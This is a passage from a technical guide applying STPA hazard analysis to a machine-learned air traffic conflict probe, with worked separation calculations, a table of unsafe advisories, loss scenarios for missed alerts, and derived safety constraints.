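$$d(t)=\sqrt{2}\times 7.5\,|5-t|\approx 10.61\,|5-t|$$

This is less than 5 nautical miles when |5 − *t*| is less than 0.471, which means from 4.53 to 5.47 minutes from now. If B climbs at *c* feet a minute, its height is 29,000 + *ct*. It is within 1,000 feet of A while it is between 34,000 and 36,000 feet, so from 5,000/*c* to 7,000/*c* minutes from now. The aircraft lose separation if the two periods overlap:

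$$\frac{5000}{c}<5.471\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{7000}{c}>4.529\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 914<c<1546$$

If B climbs at less than 914 feet a minute, it is still more than 1,000 feet below A when the horizontal danger ends. If it climbs at more than 1,546 feet a minute, it is already more than 1,000 feet above A when the horizontal danger begins. At 1,200 feet a minute, B reaches A's level just as both aircraft reach the crossing point. If B's climb rate varies, its average rate up to the moment being checked replaces *c*.

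The simplest remedy is to stop B at FL 340. At 1,200 feet a minute, B passes that level in four minutes and ten seconds, and after that the controller has to turn one of the aircraft. If the centre has decided that controllers and pilots need three minutes between an alert and the loss of separation, the alert is due within the next minute and a half. The three minutes are a placeholder, where Leveson and Thomas would write "TBD" (to be determined) until somebody has worked out the figure.

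### The table

The table applies STPA's four types of unsafe action to the tool's advisories and to cases where it gives none. A and B are any pair of aircraft like the one above, and C is a third aircraft nearby.

| Type | Unsafe advisory, with its context | Unsafe controller action it can lead to | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | UA-1: The tool gives no alert when A and B will lose separation under their present clearances. | CA-1: The tactical controller does not stop B's climb when B will pass through A's level within 5 nautical miles of A. | H-1 |
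| Not given | UA-2: The tool reports no conflict for a climb that the controller is trying out on the display, when that climb would make B lose separation from A. | CA-2: The tactical controller clears B to climb when B will meet A on the way. | H-1 |
| Given wrongly | UA-3: The tool alerts for A and B when they will stay separated and C or closed airspace lies beside A's route. | CA-3: The tactical controller turns A when the turn leads towards C or into the closed airspace. | H-1, H-2, H-3 |
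| Given wrongly | UA-4: The tool alerts for A and B but shows B crossing above A when B will cross below. | CA-4: The tactical controller tells B to climb faster when a faster climb will bring it to A's level at the crossing. | H-1 |
| Too late | UA-5: The tool first alerts when A and B are less than three minutes from losing separation. | CA-5: The tactical controller tells B to level off below A when B can no longer do so. | H-1 |
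| Too early | UA-6: The tool alerts before B has begun to climb, when nobody can yet choose a remedy and no reminder will follow. | CA-6: The planning controller does not pass the conflict on when B starts its climb. | H-1 |
| Wrong order | UA-7: The tool lists A and B below another pair when A and B need action sooner. | CA-7: The tactical controller deals with the other pair when B needs an instruction at once. | H-1 |
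| Withdrawn too soon | UA-8: The tool removes the alert when A and B will still lose separation and no controller has acted. | CA-8: The planning controller drops the conflict when the tactical controller does not yet know of it. | H-1 |
| Flickering | UA-9: The tool shows and removes the alert on successive updates when A and B will lose separation. | CA-9: The tactical controller waits for the display to settle when B needs an instruction at once. | H-1 |
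| Kept too long | UA-10: The tool keeps the alert on the display when A and B have already passed each other. | CA-10: The tactical controller holds B at FL 340 when the levels above are free. | H-3 |

UA-1 is the missed alert. If the tool predicts that B will climb at 1,800 feet a minute, its predicted path has B more than 2,000 feet above A by the time they come within 5 miles of each other, so it shows no alert. If B actually climbs at 1,200 feet a minute, the two aircraft meet.

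UA-4 is easier to overlook, because the tool does issue an alert and a test that only counts alerts would score it as a success. Suppose B is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute and the tool predicts 1,450. The display shows B passing 1,250 feet above A at the crossing point, with a slight infringement just before it. A controller relying on the display could reasonably ask B for another 200 feet a minute as a small correction, which would raise B's actual rate to 1,200 and put both aircraft in the same place. Leveson and Thomas advise checking every action that includes a quantity for values that are too small, too large or in the wrong direction. An alert includes several quantities, such as the time, the place and the predicted heights.

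UA-3 links to H-1 because an unnecessary avoiding action can create the hazard it was meant to prevent. *Assuring Safety of NextGen Procedures* (Fleming, Leveson and Placke, 2013) lists a similar case. It analyses a procedure that lets an airliner over the ocean climb or descend through the level of another aircraft on the same track, with less than the usual spacing. Its table includes the crew breaking off the manoeuvre unnecessarily, because doing so may itself violate the minimum spacing.

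Reducing either UA-5 or UA-6 can increase the other. According to Galouzeau de Villepin, EUROCONTROL's medium-term probe had a setting that let a centre delay displaying conflicts, so that controllers in busy sectors were not confused by too many entries. For example, a conflict detected 15 minutes ahead could be kept off the display until ten minutes remained. Anyone who uses such a setting to fix UA-6 has to check that it has not caused UA-5.

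For UA-7, the analyst first has to determine the right order for conflicts. Galouzeau de Villepin requires controllers to take conflicts in order of criticality, not by time alone. *A Human-Centered Approach to Developing Safe Systems* (Daouk, 2002), which covers the same probe, recommends a chronological list because controllers handle conflicts in that order in practice and seldom think about severity. If the display follows one rule and the training follows the other, UA-7 can occur even when every component works as specified.

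Flickering should have its own row in any analysis of a learned tool. A conventional probe may flicker when noisy radar data push a pair back and forth across the threshold, but it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A generative model can give different answers for the same inputs. Suppose a pair has a 25 per cent chance of conflict under the model, and at each update the tool draws 20 new pairs of trajectories and alerts if at least five of them lose separation. Even if the inputs stay the same, the alert will appear on about 59 per cent of updates, and the display will change on nearly half of them.

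### From an entry to a numbered constraint

Leveson and Thomas give every entry five parts: who acts, which type of unsafe action it is, the action, the context and the link to hazards. In UA-1 these are the tool, "gives no", the alert, "when A and B will lose separation under their present clearances", and H-1. Turning the entry around produces a constraint on the tool:

C-1: The tool must alert for A and B at least three minutes before they lose separation under their present clearances. [UA-1, UA-5]

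Anyone who later asks why the software has this requirement can trace it from C-1 through UA-1, CA-1 and H-1 to L-1 and L-2. If the centre changes the separation minimum in H-1, it can follow the same links back to find which constraints to review.

More detailed constraints can be listed under the general one. Fleming and Leveson do this for an American plan in which aircraft fly agreed trajectories in space and time. Under their SC-I.1, controllers must not direct an aircraft back onto its agreed trajectory when that trajectory has a conflict. SC-I.1.a adds that separation takes precedence over keeping to the trajectory in all procedures, software and displays. Under SC-I.1.a.ii, a separation alert should be more prominent than a simultaneous alert about straying from the trajectory. For the learned tool, C-1.a might require it to meet C-1 when one aircraft is climbing, and C-1.a.i might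 require it to do so in the first minute of a climb, when there is little radar data on the climb rate.

Constraints derived this way can be impossible to satisfy together. Inverting UA-3 gives the constraint that the tool must not alert for pairs that will stay separated. Suppose the best available prediction in the constructed encounter is that B will climb at between 1,400 and 1,700 feet a minute, with every rate equally likely. About half of those rates lead to a loss of separation. Whether the tool alerts or stays silent, it will break either this constraint or the one against missed alerts in about half of such encounters. The table shows this clash, but deciding how many false alerts to accept for each missed one requires numbers that the table does not contain.

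### The analysis of EUROCONTROL's probe

Galouzeau de Villepin and Daouk wrote their theses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as part of a joint project with EUROCONTROL, and Leveson supervised both. They used an older method than STPA, listing the hazards in a preliminary hazard analysis and using a fault tree to break each one down into the combinations of events that could cause it.

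Daouk drew the system boundary around the probe, the software for coordination between sectors, the planning and tactical controllers of one sector, and the information that passes through their display. Pilots, neighbouring controllers, the short-term safety nets and the systems that supply flight data were outside the boundary. Both theses name the same three hazards: two controlled aircraft violating minimum separation, an aircraft entering restricted airspace without authorisation, and an aircraft getting too close to the ground. Galouzeau de Villepin worked out the fault tree only for the separation hazard.

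In that tree, one route to the hazard is that the controllers do not detect the conflict, which requires them to miss it both with the probe and without it. The controller's own scan thus counts as a backup. But the thesis also requires training to preserve controllers' ability to find conflicts unaided, because people naturally come to rely on automation. If they do, the two failures are no longer independent, and the backup is weakest for the conflicts that a trusted tool misses.

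The tracing method is still a good model. Galouzeau de Villepin wrote assumptions about other systems with "will", requirements with "shall" and constraints with "must", numbered each one, and put the numbers at the ends of the fault tree's branches. Daouk traced principles about controllers' work to the same numbered requirements. Some of the tree's references are wrong, however. The branch about frequent false alarms points to requirement 1.52, on sending conflict data to the arrival manager, apparently instead of 1.51, on controllers' trust. The branch about workload points to 1.54, but the list ends at 1.53. Somebody probably removed a requirement and renumbered the rest, which is a good reason never to reuse or shift a number.

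A link can also have the correct number but lead to the wrong content. Daouk states a principle that controllers should be able to hide a problem for a while, after which it should reappear automatically. The requirement listed beneath it bans optional displays once the probe has detected a conflict, but doesn't let controllers hide a problem or make it reappear. Daouk offers these links as illustrations of the method and does not call them complete. A program that checks whether every principle has a requirement would still pass this one, so a person has to read the text at both ends of each link.

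The three hazards and most of the controllers' part of the fault tree apply unchanged to a learned tool. However the tool computes trajectories, the planning controller may pass on a conflict too late, the tactical controller may not know who is responsible for it, and a badly designed display may mislead both.

The 2001 analysis's treatment of trajectories does not carry over to a learned tool. It took them as an assumption from the flight data system, which was outside its boundary. The fault tree has a branch for conflict calculations "based on inaccurate aircraft trajectories", but no requirement is attached to it. The probe's own accuracy requirements are strict (within 1 second, 0.1 nautical miles and 50 feet), but they cover rounding and approximations in the conflict calculation and exclude errors in its inputs. A probe that received a trajectory with B climbing at 1,800 feet a minute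 could meet all three and still miss the conflict. The design relied on two other protections, a margin of uncertainty around each trajectory and a separate monitoring aid that detected when an aircraft strayed from its prediction. An analyst of a learned tool has to extend the boundary to include the predictor, its training data and the people who update it.

One constraint in the thesis forbids the probe from performing conflict detection while the monitoring aid detects a deviation, because the results would be unreliable. But if aircraft B climbs at 1,200 feet a minute instead of the predicted 1,800, it is deviating, and that is when the controller most needs an alert. Anyone filling in the "not given" row of a table of unsafe advisories would have to consider this case. It is also unclear how the probe could follow this constraint, since the thesis says elsewhere that the probe does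 not interact with the monitoring aid.

The theses do not cover two further properties of learned tools. The 2001 display showed the probe's current settings, such as the prediction horizon, on request, and only a supervisor could change them. But retraining can change which pairs a learned tool reports without changing any of these settings. The theses' rules for when to recalculate a conflict also assume that recalculating from the same data gives the same answer, which may not be true of a learned tool.

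Published STPAs of machine-learned components are of limited help with this step. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports an analysis done before the July 2023 flight test of a large uncrewed aircraft. Its neural network, trained by trial and error, computes actions from the aircraft's state, safety limits and surroundings. The network is itself a controlling element, so its outputs can go directly into a list of unsafe control actions. A conflict probe acts only through people, so each row of the table above needs a controller action beside the advisory. Analysts have also tried STPA on systems as different as a linear regression and a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and the basic steps worked with a few adaptations.

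### Errors a reviewer can catch

The most common fault is an entry with no context, such as "The tool does not alert." This describes normal operation, because most of the time a probe should not alert. If the advisory as written could ever be the right one, the context is missing or too loose. "The tool does not alert, resulting in a collision" has the same fault, since it gives the outcome instead of the situation in which the tool should have alerted. A context that describes a controller's belief instead of the actual situation also needs rewriting.

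Words like "unsafe" and "dangerous" also leave the conditions unspecified, yet even experienced analysts use them. Fleming and colleagues, for example, require the flight crew not to continue the manoeuvre "when it would be dangerous to do so". Neither a pilot nor a programmer can apply that constraint without knowing which conditions count as dangerous, and the analysis was meant to identify those conditions.

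An empty cell may be correct, but the analyst should justify it. An analyst who treats an alert as a single event may mark "stopped too soon" as not applicable and miss UA-8 and UA-9. Leveson and Thomas show that the problem can be written either as an action stopped too soon or as a separate stop action taken too early. If the software sends separate messages to start and stop an alert, the analyst treats stopping as its own action and lists the cases in which it comes too early.

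Analysts often give "the model is inaccurate" as a cause when they begin to explain the entries. It resembles the "human error" and "design flaw, coding error" that Fleming and Leveson found in an official hazard analysis of the American trajectory plan. They object that such causes do not explain why the error occurs or how it leads to the hazard, and so produce equally vague remedies, such as "extensive testing". The equivalent for a learned tool is "retrain on more data". A reviewer can ask what requirement would follow from the stated cause. The only requirement that follows from "the model is inaccurate" is "the model must be accurate", whereas "the tool predicts a typical climb rate for B's type because it does not receive B's mass" suggests several, such as obtaining the mass, widening the predicted range or correcting the rate from radar.

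### What the table cannot settle

Since the entries have no probabilities, Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they trace to. In an en-route sector this hardly separates them, because nine of the ten entries above trace to L-1. Fleming and colleagues argue that nobody can put a probability on many of the human causes, because these depend on context and on working conditions that may not have been designed yet. Their argument is fair for a controller's misreading of a display, but less so for the tool's own missed alerts, which a centre can count using recorded traffic.

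Percentages without contexts have the opposite weakness, because they don't show which kinds of conflict a tool misses. EUROCONTROL required its probe to detect at least 95 per cent of the conflicts that would almost certainly become real if no controller acted, and Galouzeau de Villepin complains that it explained neither the figure nor "almost certainly". Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 such conflicts involve a climb like B's. A tool that missed all 40 and caught everything else would score 96 per cent and pass. With the table, a tester would know to check those 40, and the percentage missed would then show how bad the problem was.

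There is also no proof that the list is complete. Leveson and Thomas claim completeness only for the four types of unsafe action. Analysts supply the contexts from their knowledge of the sector, and they can miss one. Fleming and colleagues identified 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents on the oceanic procedure. One gap arose from an assumption in the documents that the other aircraft would keep to its flight plan. UA-1 contains a similar assumption in the words "under their present clearances". If A loses cabin pressure and dives from FL 350 towards B, no row in the table requires an alert.

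## Tracing missed and late alerts to their causes

A missed alert (UA-1) and a late one (UA-5) often have the same cause and differ only in whether the prediction is corrected in time. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes an engineering test in which the FAA's conventional probe eventually alerted for nearly every conflict, so the testers counted late alerts as misses. A learned tool that updates from radar may well fail the same way, finding the conflict when little time is left to resolve it.

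In the constructed encounter, A is level at FL 350 and B is climbing through 29,000 feet, five minutes from the point where their tracks cross. Suppose the tool predicts that B will climb at 2,000 feet a minute. B would then be about 3,000 feet above A when the horizontal distance falls below 5 nautical miles, so the tool gives no alert. B actually climbs at 1,300 feet a minute, so the aircraft lose separation just over four and a half minutes from now, and B is 500 feet above A when their tracks cross.

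Five loss scenarios, numbered LS-1 to LS-5, can produce this silence or one like it. They call for different constraints.

### LS-1: The model has learned the controller's rescue

Recorded tracks show what aircraft did after controllers had separated them. When earlier flights like B met crossing traffic at FL 350, a controller usually stopped them at FL 340 or turned them. A model fitted to those tracks predicts that B will also level off or turn. It therefore detects no conflict, and the controller gets no alert to issue the instruction that would make B do so.

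Let *X* be the present situation, *L* a later loss of separation and *I* an intervention by a controller. A model fitted to recorded traffic estimates

$$P(L\mid X)=P(I\mid X)\,P(L\mid X,I)+P(\text{no }I\mid X)\,P(L\mid X,\text{no }I)$$

A conflict probe needs to estimate *P*(*L* | *X*, do(no *I*)), the probability of a loss of separation if nobody intervenes, instead of the probability of a loss in recorded traffic, where controllers do intervene. In causal inference, "do" marks a condition that is imposed instead of merely observed. Suppose 1,000 recorded pairs would all have lost separation if left alone, and controllers solved 998 of them. The probability of a loss is then 0.2 per cent in the recorded traffic and 100 per cent without intervention. A model that predicts 0.2 per cent is perfectly calibrated on the recorded traffic, so a calibration test on that traffic cannot reveal that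 the model underestimates the risk without intervention.

Removing the flights that controllers stopped or turned from the training data doesn't help much, because controllers intervene where they expect a conflict. They stop slow climbers below crossing traffic and let fast ones keep climbing. The uninterrupted climbs left in the data are therefore mostly fast, and a model fitted to them could easily predict 2,000 feet a minute for an aircraft that will climb at 1,300.

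Christien and Zeghal, researchers at EUROCONTROL, deliberately trained neural networks to learn how controllers resolve conflicts, so that they could propose solutions controllers would accept. They used 2018 tracks and flight plans from the Maastricht control centre to train the networks to predict conflict-free positions five minutes ahead. In 72 per cent of cases the flight carried on as before, so they rebalanced the data to make half the cases involve a change, using thresholds of 2 nautical miles and 1,000 feet. Their better model had a median error of 1.3 nautical miles and 500 feet in the cases with a change, compared with 0.4 nautical miles and 23 feet in the others. It did better than their baseline, so the tracks contain patterns a model can learn, but the errors are large compared with the separation minima. The changes also include routine climbs and turns, so these figures don't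 show how often the model predicted a controller's action to resolve a conflict.

Giving a model more information can make this fault worse. Christien and Zeghal's better model received a list of the flights in the sector. Such a model can learn that B levels off when A is in the way, whereas a model given just B's track can learn only that flights often level off around there.

A tester can check for this by deleting A from the input and running the prediction again. If no controller is going to intervene, B's path should not depend on A, because en-route crews don't normally steer around other traffic on their own. If the model predicts that B will climb to FL 390 when A is absent but level off at FL 340 when A is present, it has learned to predict the controller's intervention. For a model that takes one aircraft at a time, the tester can look for predicted level-offs that no clearance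 requires.

C-2: The tool must predict each aircraft's path under its present clearance, on the assumption that no controller will issue another. [UA-1]

Developers can work towards C-2 by giving the model the clearance as an input and truncating each training track at the next clearance. Truncating tracks is better than deleting them because it keeps slow climbs in the data up to the point where a controller stopped them. This approach requires a record of every clearance, including those that controllers gave only by voice.

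Another approach is to create conflicts by shifting recorded tracks in time. The FAA's testers shifted tracks from the Washington centre until enough of them conflicted, which gave about 17,000 encounters. *The Concept of an Early Warning System for Supporting Air Traffic Control* (2025) uses the same method, pairing each of 200 arrivals at Warsaw with every other at four time offsets to make 160,000 training examples. Shifting removes whatever a controller did to keep the two aircraft apart, but each track still contains turns and level-offs that a controller ordered because of a third aircraft.

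Forecasts that include the controller's intervention are the right ones for estimating a sector's workload, and in a conflict probe they would spare controllers some alerts about conflicts they are already solving. But these forecasts stay accurate only as long as controllers keep finding those conflicts without the tool's help.

### LS-2: The tool has the wrong clearance

C-2 makes the tool depend on knowing the clearance. Suppose the tactical controller clears B to FL 330 and later clears it to FL 390 by radio, but forgets to enter the second clearance. The tool predicts that B will level off 2,000 feet below A and gives no alert. It also gives no alert if the controller clears B to FL 330 and enters this correctly, but the crew mishears or sets the wrong level and B climbs through FL 330, which is called a level bust.

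B's track shows neither error until B passes FL 330, a little over three minutes from now. If the tool rejects the clearance only once B is 300 feet too high, B is by then 32 seconds from passing FL 340 and 73 seconds from the loss of separation. A better climb model would not help, because the predicted climb rate was not the problem. No tool that relies on tracks and the entered clearance can give three minutes' warning in this case.

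Many aircraft provide an earlier sign by transmitting the level that the crew has selected on the autopilot via Mode S. If that level differs from the one in the centre's computers, the difference can show up within seconds of the crew setting it. This comparison reveals forgotten entries and misheard clearances, but not cases where the crew selects the right level and then flies through it.

C-3: When an aircraft's selected level differs from the level the controller entered, the tool must check for conflicts on the way to both. [UA-1, UA-5]

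Some designs do not use clearances, so wrong clearances cannot affect their output. The Warsaw system takes no flight plan data so that it keeps working if the flight plan system fails. This is an advantage, but according to the article, planned trajectories should improve the system's results.

The rules for selecting test encounters can exclude this scenario. In a second FAA test, on traffic from the Chicago centre, the engineers left out encounters in which a flight was well off its route. Rein and colleagues explain that alerts for those flights would have inflated the false alarm rate. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring false alarms, but in a test for missed alerts it would remove many of the flights for which the system had incorrect intent information.

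### LS-3: The model averages two manoeuvres

Suppose half the recorded flights in B's position continue straight and half turn 30 degrees left, which takes them behind the crossing traffic. The straight path meets A at the crossing point, and the left turn misses A by 13.7 nautical miles. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the two paths, which misses A by 7.6 nautical miles. The tool therefore gives no alert, although half of these flights would reach the crossing point at the same time as A.

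The averaged path contains a false slowdown. B would stay at 450 knots on either path, but its predicted ground speed drops to 435 knots because averaging two velocities with the same speed but different directions gives a lower speed. To look for this error, a tester can search the predictions for unexplained slowdowns where traffic divides.

C-4: Where an aircraft may follow either of two distinct paths, the tool must check each path for conflicts separately. [UA-1]

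If the left turns in the data were controllers' own solutions, LS-3 is partly a case of LS-1, and meeting C-2 would remove those turns. Averaging would still be a problem for choices that a clearance leaves open, such as when the crew begins a climb.

### LS-4: The tool draws too few samples

A model that generates many trajectories can represent the two manoeuvres separately, but a small sample may leave out the dangerous one. An outcome with a 2 per cent probability has a 36 per cent chance of being absent from 50 independent samples. A tool would need 149 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

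Missing a rare outcome matters less for ordinary alerts, because a probe that alerts at a probability of 20 per cent would not alert on a 2 per cent outcome even if the sample included it. For such a probe, a small sample is a problem because it makes the estimated probability less accurate. If the true probability is 30 per cent, 50 samples will contain fewer than ten conflicts, too few for an alert, on about 4 per cent of updates. If it is exactly 20 per cent, this will happen on 44 per cent of updates. Missing the rare outcome matters when it is serious enough for the centre to want an alert even at 2 per cent, for example when B might fail to level off just below A.

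New samples soon correct this kind of miss. A tool that draws 50 samples every three seconds draws 1,000 in a minute, and the chance that an outcome with a 2 per cent probability appears in none of them is less than two in a billion. But designers may reuse the same random numbers at every update so that alerts don't flicker (UA-9). An outcome missing from the first 50 samples is then likely to be missing from the next 50 too, so a miss that would have lasted a few seconds could last for minutes.

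A tester can detect the problem by running one recorded moment many times with new random numbers. If the alert appears in some runs but not others, the sample is too small.

C-5: At each update, the tool must draw enough samples to have at least a 95 per cent chance of including any outcome for which the centre wants an alert. [UA-1, UA-9]

The 95 per cent is a placeholder.

### LS-5: A filter or threshold removes the pair

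A controller may get no alert even when the predicted trajectories are right. Many probes save computing time by discarding pairs of aircraft that seem too far apart to matter before comparing their trajectories in detail. The FAA's engineers, for instance, limited their Washington test to pairs that at some time came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. This is harmless in a test that already has both complete tracks. But if a live tool applied the same limits to present positions, it would not compare A and B in detail for the first 2.6 minutes, leaving 1.9 minutes before they lost separation.

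After the comparison, the system applies an alert threshold. The Warsaw network gives each pair a number between 0 and 1 and warns above 0.3. Its developers set this threshold low because they preferred false alerts to missed conflicts. Undetected conflicts made up 2.82 per cent of all test cases and false alerts 11.11 per cent. Because not every test case was a conflict, the network missed more than 2.82 per cent of the conflicts. If a fifth of the pairs were conflicts, for example, it would have missed 14 per cent of them. The test pairs also came from the same 200 flights as the training pairs, so the network might miss more conflicts on new flights.

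An analyst can recognise LS-5 only if the tool records the predicted conflicts it suppresses. If the log contains only displayed alerts, the analyst cannot tell whether the tool predicted no conflict or predicted one and suppressed it.

C-6: No filter may discard a pair that could lose separation within the tool's horizon at a climb rate the aircraft can fly, and the tool must log every pair that a filter or threshold removes. [UA-1, UA-5]

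Such a filter lets more aircraft pairs through, but this mainly adds computing time, because the detailed comparison still determines which pairs produce an alert.

### How much time a corrected prediction leaves

Suppose the tool corrects its estimate of B's climb rate after two and a half minutes. B is then at 32,250 feet, and about two minutes remain before the loss of separation. This delay is plausible because Petit and colleagues' model takes about two minutes of past positions as its input, so for some time after an aircraft changes its rate of climb, part of the input still describes the old rate. A tool that kept assuming 2,000 feet a minute but restarted its prediction from B's measured height would first alert after 2.9 minutes, with 95 seconds left.

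*Operational Safety Assessment Final Report* (Damidau, Save and colleagues, 2010) sets out the steps between a short-term conflict alert and a change in the aircraft's path. The table below broadly follows that sequence and adds the planning controller, who has to pass on a conflict probe's alert. The durations are invented for the constructed encounter, and a centre would have to measure its own.

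| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Planning controller notices the alert and checks it | 20 | 20 |
| Planning controller tells the tactical controller | 10 | 30 |
| Tactical controller assesses the pair and chooses a remedy | 15 | 45 |
| Tactical controller waits for a free frequency and gives the instruction | 10 | 55 |
| Pilots read it back and set the new level | 15 | 70 |
| Aircraft levels off | 15 | 85 |

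With 122 seconds until the loss of separation, 85 seconds seems to be enough. But the simplest remedy is to stop B at FL 340, and B passes that level 81 seconds after the alert. The instruction comes slightly too late, and one blocked transmission or wrong read-back would make it much too late. The tactical controller then has to turn an aircraft, with less than a minute for the turn to take effect. The time an alert must allow therefore depends on the remedy, which C-1 leaves out:

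C-1.b: The tool must alert early enough for the controllers and pilots to stop a climbing aircraft at the last safe level below the other. [UA-5]

On these durations, the alert for B is due no later than 2 minutes and 26 seconds from now.

The first step in the table can take much longer than 20 seconds. In 2012, American centres showed the probe's alerts only on the planning controller's side of the workstation. Rein and colleagues warned that year that a controller working a sector alone in heavy traffic would probably look at that side rarely or never. An alert could then appear on time and have no effect on the traffic.

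The corrected alert also arrives at about the time STCA should give its own warning, well after the probe was supposed to have dealt with the conflict.

### Whether repeated attempts catch a miss

A tool that updates every few seconds gets many chances to find a conflict. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) calculates the probability that a detector for small drones misses a conflict at every update. The detector projects both drones straight ahead at their present velocities and reports a conflict if they will come within 50 metres of each other within a fixed look-ahead time. The researchers added random errors to the positions or velocities and ran 10,000 draws for each encounter.

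When the drones were exactly one look-ahead time away from losing separation, the detector found the conflict in 46.6 per cent of draws on average with position errors and 48.3 per cent with velocity errors. In about half the draws, the predicted loss of separation fell just beyond the look-ahead time, and in some others the drones appeared to miss each other. Conflict probes have the same problem. If a centre needs three minutes' warning and sets the probe's look-ahead time to three minutes, many alerts will be late even when the predictions are right on average.

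The researchers then treat each update as a separate trial. If *p*ₜ is the chance of detecting the conflict at time *t*, the chance of never detecting it is

$$P(\text{no detection})=\prod_{t}(1-p_t)$$

The chance of no detection before the loss of separation is practically zero for a head-on course. In a harder example, two drones will pass 45 metres apart, just inside the 50-metre limit, and the chance is 0.319 per cent with a look-ahead time of five seconds, 0.089 per cent with six and 0.025 per cent with seven. Each extra second multiplies the chance by about 0.28, which is the probability that the errors at a single update make the drones appear to pass more than 50 metres apart.

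Those percentages are probably too low for the accuracy the study assumes. The study describes positions as accurate to within 30 metres 95 per cent of the time, but its standard deviation of 6.127 metres on each axis puts 95 per cent of positions within 15 metres. If 95 per cent of errors were within 30 metres instead, the 0.319 per cent would rise to somewhat over 1 per cent.

A more serious problem is that Rahman and colleagues assume the trials are independent and do not test this. The assumption is doubtful even for drones, because satellite navigation errors often last longer than a second. For a learned tool, most causes of a miss persist from one update to the next. The training data in LS-1, the missing clearance in LS-2, the average in LS-3 and the filter in LS-5 are all still present three seconds later. Only the sampling errors in LS-4 are close to independent, and only if the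 tool draws new random numbers at each update.

Suppose a learned tool misses a conflict on 28 per cent of single updates. If the misses were independent, it would miss ten updates in a row about three times in a million. But suppose instead that in a tenth of conflicts the model is wrong about the aircraft and misses the conflict on every update, while in the rest it misses 20 per cent of updates at random. The miss rate on a single update is still 28 per cent, but the chance of ten misses in a row is about one in ten.

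An analyst can use recorded predictions to check which of these descriptions is more accurate. The analyst takes the conflicts that the tool missed at one update and calculates the share it missed again at the next. If misses are independent, that share is 28 per cent regardless of the number of earlier misses. Under the second description, it is 49 per cent after one miss and 95 per cent after three.

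C-7: Nobody may multiply the miss rates of successive updates in a safety argument unless recorded predictions show that the misses are independent. [UA-1]

### Why the controller may not catch the miss

The tactical controller has the same radar picture as before and could notice B's slow climb unaided. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified controllers with a conflict detection aid in two simulator experiments. In the first, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

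Metzger (2001), in *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management*, reported the same pattern from three simulations with professional controllers and suggested that their eye movements could explain it. Metzger is also first author of the 2005 article, which may draw on the same experiments, so the two may not be independent evidence. All the simulations used Free Flight, a concept in which controllers mostly monitor traffic and step in only when necessary. In an ordinary sector, a controller who has cleared B to climb may remember to watch it, so the effect could be weaker there.

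A missed alert is also harder to notice than a false alarm, which at least directs attention to something the person can check. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people monitored three automated displays that were right 70, 85 and 95 per cent of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse when their workload was high. They also divided their attention almost equally among the three displays and were about as good at spotting failures on each. If controllers behave the same way, they may trust a new learned probe as much as the established tools beside it. The task was not air traffic control, so the ratio of two and a half may not apply to controllers.

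Other studies find that imperfect aids usually help. Rein and colleagues combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies, most of them outside air traffic control, and estimated that an aid improves performance once it is right more than about 65 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to 72 per cent). Only two studies, both from one research group, found any harm. One of the 12, by Rovira and Parasuraman, tested certified air traffic controllers. An aid that caught two thirds of the conflicts and never gave a false alert barely changed their performance (0.07 standard deviations). An aid that caught every conflict, but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts, improved their performance by about half a standard deviation. The second aid was also right more often overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of misses.

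These results are compatible with Metzger and Parasuraman's, because an aid can help on average and do harm in the cases it misses. In an invented example, controllers without a tool find 90 per cent of conflicts in time. With one, they find 99 per cent of the conflicts it reports but only 60 per cent of those it misses. If the tool reports 950 out of every 1,000 conflicts, controllers overlook about 30 instead of 100. But they overlook 20 of the 50 that the tool misses, compared with five of those 50 if they had no tool. At these rates, the tool does more harm than good overall if it reports fewer than 77 per cent of conflicts.

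The 65 per cent figure is a poor acceptance limit for a conflict probe. Rein and colleagues found that the FAA's probe exceeded it when they gave credit for every harmless pair the probe correctly ignored, but fell below it when they gave no such credit. They also combined only studies with participants who had encountered the aid's errors in training or knew that it made some. Controllers who have used a learned tool that worked well for months may be less prepared for a miss than those participants were.

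C-8: The centre must not raise a sector's capacity because of the tool until its controllers have shown in simulation that they can find the conflicts the tool misses. [CA-1]

The simulation should include slow climbs like B's, in heavy traffic and without warning, after a long run of correct alerts.

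## Tracing nuisance alerts and their effect on controllers

Because conflicts are rare, a probe can detect nearly all of them and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose a probe checks 10,000 pairs of aircraft in a day, of which 20 would lose separation if nobody acted. It detects 95 per cent of those 20 and alerts for 0.5 per cent of the other 9,980 pairs. Controllers see 19 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so roughly 28 per cent of the alerts are true.

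If *p* is the share of pairs in conflict, *d* the share of conflicts that the probe detects and *f* the share of other pairs for which it alerts, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are true}=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

The share of alerts that are correct depends on the traffic as well as the probe. In a sector with five conflicts among 10,000 aircraft pairs, only 9 per cent of the same probe's alerts would be correct. A supplier could still call the probe 99.5 per cent reliable by counting every harmless pair it correctly ignores.

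### What a stricter threshold gains and costs

The usual remedy for nuisance alerts is to raise the alert threshold. To illustrate the drawback, we assume that the probe scores each pair of aircraft, and that the scores of conflicts and of other pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. Real scores may be distributed differently, but the pattern is typical. The figures are daily averages.

| Threshold | Conflicts detected (of 20) | Conflicts missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
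|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.0 | 1.0 | 50 | 28% |
| Stricter | 17.4 | 2.6 | 10 | 64% |
| Strictest | 14.7 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 90% |

The first step removes about 25 false alerts for each extra conflict missed, which some centres might accept, but the second removes only three. A better predictor can reduce false alerts without missing more conflicts. If it still detected 19 conflicts but gave only ten false alerts, 66 per cent of its alerts would be true.

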